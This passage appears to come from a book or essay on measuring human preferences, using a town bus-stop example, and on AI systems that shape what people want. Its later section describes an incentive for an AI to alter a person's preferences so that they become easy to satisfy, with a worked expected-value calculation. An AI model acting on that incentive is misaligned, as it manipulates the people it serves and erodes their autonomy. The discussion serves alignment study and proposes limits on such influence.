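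A supporter of ranges can reply that the measured ones were too narrow. In a 2015 model by Drew Fudenberg and colleagues, people randomise to protect themselves against choosing wrongly, and the range doesn't capture all of their uncertainty, so a valuation could fall outside it. But that model requires people to be equally sensitive to differences in value in the range task and in direct choices. Shi and colleagues' typical estimates of sensitivity were 6.5 and 4.6 from the ranges for the two bets, and only 0.3 from direct choices.

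An AI system that reported ranges would therefore have to make them wide enough to cover the results of several methods, because a range elicited by one method depends partly on that method. It should also avoid acting on the midpoint as if it were a measurement. If Ines's range is £40 to £120, a payment of £80 may be a reasonable compromise, but it isn't an estimate of her true minimum.

### Values that depend on how they are made

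Slovic's claim that people construct preferences goes further than saying that preferences are imprecise, because an imprecise preference could still exist as a range before anyone asks about it. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise his view, people build an ordering of options from whichever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than already having a complete one that someone could reveal. Ghafouri and colleagues compare this with John Zaller's account of political opinion, in which people hold many considerations on each side of an issue and answer according to the ones that come to mind.

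John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade argued in 1999 that if measuring a preference means helping to build it, researchers need something like a building code. Under such a code, the town's system would check whether Ines had arrived at £50 in a good way, rather than whether £50 was her true minimum. She might hear a recording of a night bus, learn how many will stop each night, consider the benefits as well as the drawbacks, and have a week to change her mind. The system would have to justify each step to her and to Martin.

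The most extreme version comes from Nick Chater, one of the psychologists who developed decision by sampling. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs and desires. The mind improvises an answer each time and stays fairly consistent by following its own precedents. If he is right, a week's reflection gives Ines another improvised answer, based on more information, rather than bringing her closer to what she really wants.

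Itamar Simonson, who had helped to show how much choices depend on the other options available, replied in 2008 that some preferences exist before anyone asks about them. People can be disposed to like or dislike something they have never come across, and find out when they do. Ariely and colleagues' experiments with noise are famous as evidence that preferences are constructed, but they also lend some support to Simonson's view. No anchor led people to ask for less money to hear 60 seconds of screaming than to hear 10. It is hard to believe that the experimenter's question created their dislike of the noise.

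Both sides can be right if they are describing different things. Ines may be disposed to wake at the sound of an engine without there being a definite number of pounds that avoiding it is worth to her, and she may strongly dislike waking without her dislike being 1.5 times as strong as Martin's. Simonson's reply defends the direction of many preferences and perhaps their rough strength, but it gives much less support to an exact ratio. Under the discovered preference hypothesis, practice reveals a consistent preference that a person already had, which would require something more definite than a disposition.

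If we judge a preference by the procedure that produced it, someone must also judge the procedure. One test is whether people approve of their own answers after hearing the arguments, but their approval also depends on how the arguments are presented. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky asked people which answers to Allais's choices were rational, and people disagreed. Armstrong and Mindermann recount that when Slovic and Tversky then argued for one side, some participants contradicted their earlier assessment. For those participants, a procedure that included the argument would have produced a different "considered" preference from one that left it out.

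Standards for measuring preferences can still be useful without identifying one perfect procedure. A procedure that misleads Ines about the number of buses is worse than one that tells her the truth, whatever she would have wanted otherwise. But two good procedures may give different results, as when one shows her both possible sites together and the other shows them separately. The system then has to choose between them for some other reason. To avoid choosing whichever gives the result it favors, it should commit to one procedure before it sees anyone's answers and use it for everyone.

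### Doing without a hidden value

Other economists try to avoid the question of what lies behind people's choices. Thoma recommends Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's (2009) approach as one that doesn't commit the precision fallacy. They count one option as better for a person than another only if the person consistently favours it across contexts. They set aside choices that rest on a clear mistake, such as a false belief. If the remaining choices conflict, they don't count either option as better.

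Suppose Ines refuses every payment below £40 and accepts every payment above £120, however the town asks, but her answers for sums in between depend on the method. Bernheim and Rangel's approach implies that she is better off with the stop and £130 than with neither, and worse off with the stop and £30. It doesn't determine whether she is better or worse off with the stop and £80. These figures match those for an imprecise preference, but here they only summarise her choices, so the approach doesn't have to assume that a range exists in her mind.

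The approach can be too demanding if people make occasional slips. Suppose Ines prefers a noise barrier to a parking permit, and chooses it 95% of the time in any context. The chance that she never contradicts herself is 60% if the system asks in ten contexts, but only 8% if it asks in fifty. Under a strict rule, collecting more evidence would therefore usually leave the system with no verdict. The system could ignore a few contrary choices, but it would then need a model of how often people slip, which is the kind of assumption the approach was meant to avoid. It would also have to decide which choices are clear mistakes. Pricing a bet at more than it could ever pay is surely one, but pricing it too high because of an anchor is harder to classify.

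*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) discusses a similarly cautious rule that Micah Carroll and colleagues proposed for AI systems whose actions may change what people want. Under this rule, a system should act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every preference the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so a system that followed the rule would probably often do nothing. For the town, that means having no night bus, which is better for Ines and Martin than for the people waiting in the rain.

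Robert Sugden would give up on ranking people's welfare. He judges institutions by the opportunities they give people to get whatever they turn out to want, even if those wants are inconsistent. The town could invite Ines and Martin to each name a payment and put the stop outside the home of whoever asks for less, without estimating anyone's minimum or measuring how much either of them minds. Ines would get the stop and £50 a month, and Martin would keep his quiet street.

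However, Ines might accept £50 only because she is short of money, and a different question might have led her to ask for £90. Sugden answers that people can treat their choices as their own whatever prompted them, and need not regret having had the chance to make them. This is more persuasive for a purchase than for a bus stop on a shared street. Before the auction starts, the town has to decide that residents have a right to refuse the stop, and what to do about Ines's neighbours, who will hear the buses and receive nothing. Giving people opportunities can replace measuring their preferences when each person's choice affects mainly that person, but when one person's opportunity reduces another's, the town still needs a way to compare the two.

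### Three people and three methods

Suppose the town can pay to soundproof one home, and wants to help the person with the most at stake. Its system measures how much Ana, Ben and Cleo mind the noise by three methods. In each method it also asks about a weekly bin lorry, and scales everyone's answers so that the lorry counts as 10:

| | Repeated choices | Ratings | Payments | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
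| Ana | 50 | 40 | 30 | 30–50 |
| Ben | 60 | 90 | 140 | 60–140 |
| Cleo | 45 | 60 | 80 | 45–80 |

Ben has more at stake than Ana by every method. His lowest score is higher than her highest, so the system can rank them without deciding which method is best. It can't do the same for Ana and Cleo, because Ana is slightly ahead on choices and Cleo is ahead on ratings and payments. Comparing the midpoints of their ranges, 40 and 62.5, would put Cleo ahead but hide this disagreement. Going with the majority of methods would be no better, because adding two more tasks that resemble choices could reverse the majority.

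Ben scores higher than Cleo in every column, but their ranges overlap between 60 and 80. If the system believes that each person's stake could lie anywhere in their own range, it should leave the two unranked. If it is unsure only about which method to use for everybody, it should put Ben first. It therefore needs to keep the scores from each method, not just the ends of the ranges.

Now suppose the town can soundproof either Ben's house or a building that Ana and Cleo share. Ana and Cleo's combined score is higher than Ben's by choices (95 to 60) and by ratings (100 to 90), so the shared building should come first by those two methods. Ben's score is higher by payments (140 to 110), so his house should come first by that method. Ben outranks each of them individually by every method, but whether he outranks the two together depends on the method.

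The example assumes that the bin lorry bothers all three people equally, so that a point means the same for each of them. If the lorry bothers Ana twice as much as it bothers Ben, each of her points should count double. Her range becomes 60–100, and Ben no longer clearly outranks her. Going by choices alone, a 20% difference in how much the lorry bothers them would make Ana and Ben equal. Agreement between methods doesn't rule out this error, because the same mistaken assumption can affect every column.

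If the town has to choose between Ana and Cleo, a supporter of purification would look for evidence of distortion, such as payments exaggerating Cleo's stake, and correct for it. Someone who thinks people construct their preferences would use whichever procedure the town had committed to in advance. Under Bernheim and Rangel's approach, neither claim is clearly stronger, so the town could toss a coin or give priority to whoever had gone longest without help. All of these are defensible if the town says what it is doing, but it would be wrong to announce that Cleo has 62.5 points at stake and Ana 40.

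### When the system's questions form the preference

So far, the system has only observed Ana, Ben and Cleo. A system that talks to people every day can also change what they want. Kanwal and Tran argue that asking about a preference is itself an intervention in how it forms. They therefore treat a person's preferences and beliefs as part of the situation that an AI system affects:

next situation, preferences and beliefs = result of (current situation, preferences and beliefs; what the system does; how it presents things and asks questions)

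In most methods of training AI systems, by contrast, preferences are a fixed target that stays outside the process.

Suppose Ines has no strong view about the bus stop and rates her objection at 50. Every evening for a week, the town's system asks what would bother her most about it. She thinks of engines, then voices, then litter, and by the end her rating is 80. A month later she gives the same rating, explains it well, and turns down a payment she would once have accepted. Her objection could now pass many of the usual tests of a real preference, and the system would be right that she minds the stop a great deal. But if the system had asked about her walk home from the last bus instead, she might have settled at 30 and been just as sure.

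The system may change a person's preferences by accident, but it can also have a reason to. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this incentive in an appendix. Suppose a system is 99% sure of what a person wants, but gives a 1% chance that what counts is whatever she wants after it has influenced her. If it leaves her alone, it expects to achieve 10 units of value. It could instead give her a new preference that is very easy to satisfy, worth 300 units if that preference counts and 9 if the old one does. The expected value is then (0.01 × 300) + (0.99 × 9) = 11.91, so the system does better by changing her. If she makes mistakes, it has a further reason to interfere, since it could achieve more by making the decisions itself.

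Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence preferences and propose five limits on how:

- Inner coherence. The system should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement. The person should approve of what happened, judged by the preferences they have at the end.
- Bounded influence. The person's preferences should stay fairly close to where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
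- Epistemic integrity. The system should not make the factual beliefs behind a preference less accurate.
- Empowerment under uncertainty. The less certain the system is about what a person wants, the more it should keep the person's options open.

Ines might pass the test of reflective endorsement because the questions influenced her. By the end of the week she thinks that the noise matters, so she is glad that someone made her think about it. Bounded influence is the limit that most directly addresses her case. Kanwal and Tran measure influence by adding up, over time, the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and without it. If her rating would otherwise have stayed at 50, the system has moved it by 30 points. After four weeks at 80, the total is 120, and it keeps growing even if the system never speaks to her again. The total also grows when the change is useful.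 If the system corrected a false belief that buses would stop outside all night, and her rating fell permanently from 50 to 30, the total would eventually exceed any fixed limit unless the baseline also included someone correcting the mistake.

Choosing the baseline is therefore a decision about which influences are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for a pupil it might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. For Ines, it might be a leaflet from the council, though someone has to decide what the leaflet says. Kanwal and Tran offer their limits as one reasonable set among several and leave most of the measurements for later research. They accept that the right course for the system is undetermined until people decide which changes count as improvements. Within the limits, the system tries to maximise a person's "true experienced well-being", which is also hidden and has to be inferred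 from what the person does and says. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies to that inference as well.

The town could measure part of the influence by randomly assigning residents to a week of questions about drawbacks, a week of questions about benefits, or no questions. Someone else would then ask everyone for a rating, using the same words each time. If the averages were 80, 30 and 50, the town would know that the questions mattered and roughly by how much. It still wouldn't know which rating Ines ought to have, since even the group that averaged 50 was responding to a question when it gave its ratings.

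Kanwal and Tran separate what the system does from how it asks, because they expect designers and institutions to control how it asks. A chatbot that writes its own questions controls both. The town could restore some of the separation by setting the questions and their order before anyone answers, and by never rewarding the system for how satisfied residents say they are. The questions would still influence Ines, but the system could not pick the ones most likely to give her a preference that was easy to satisfy.
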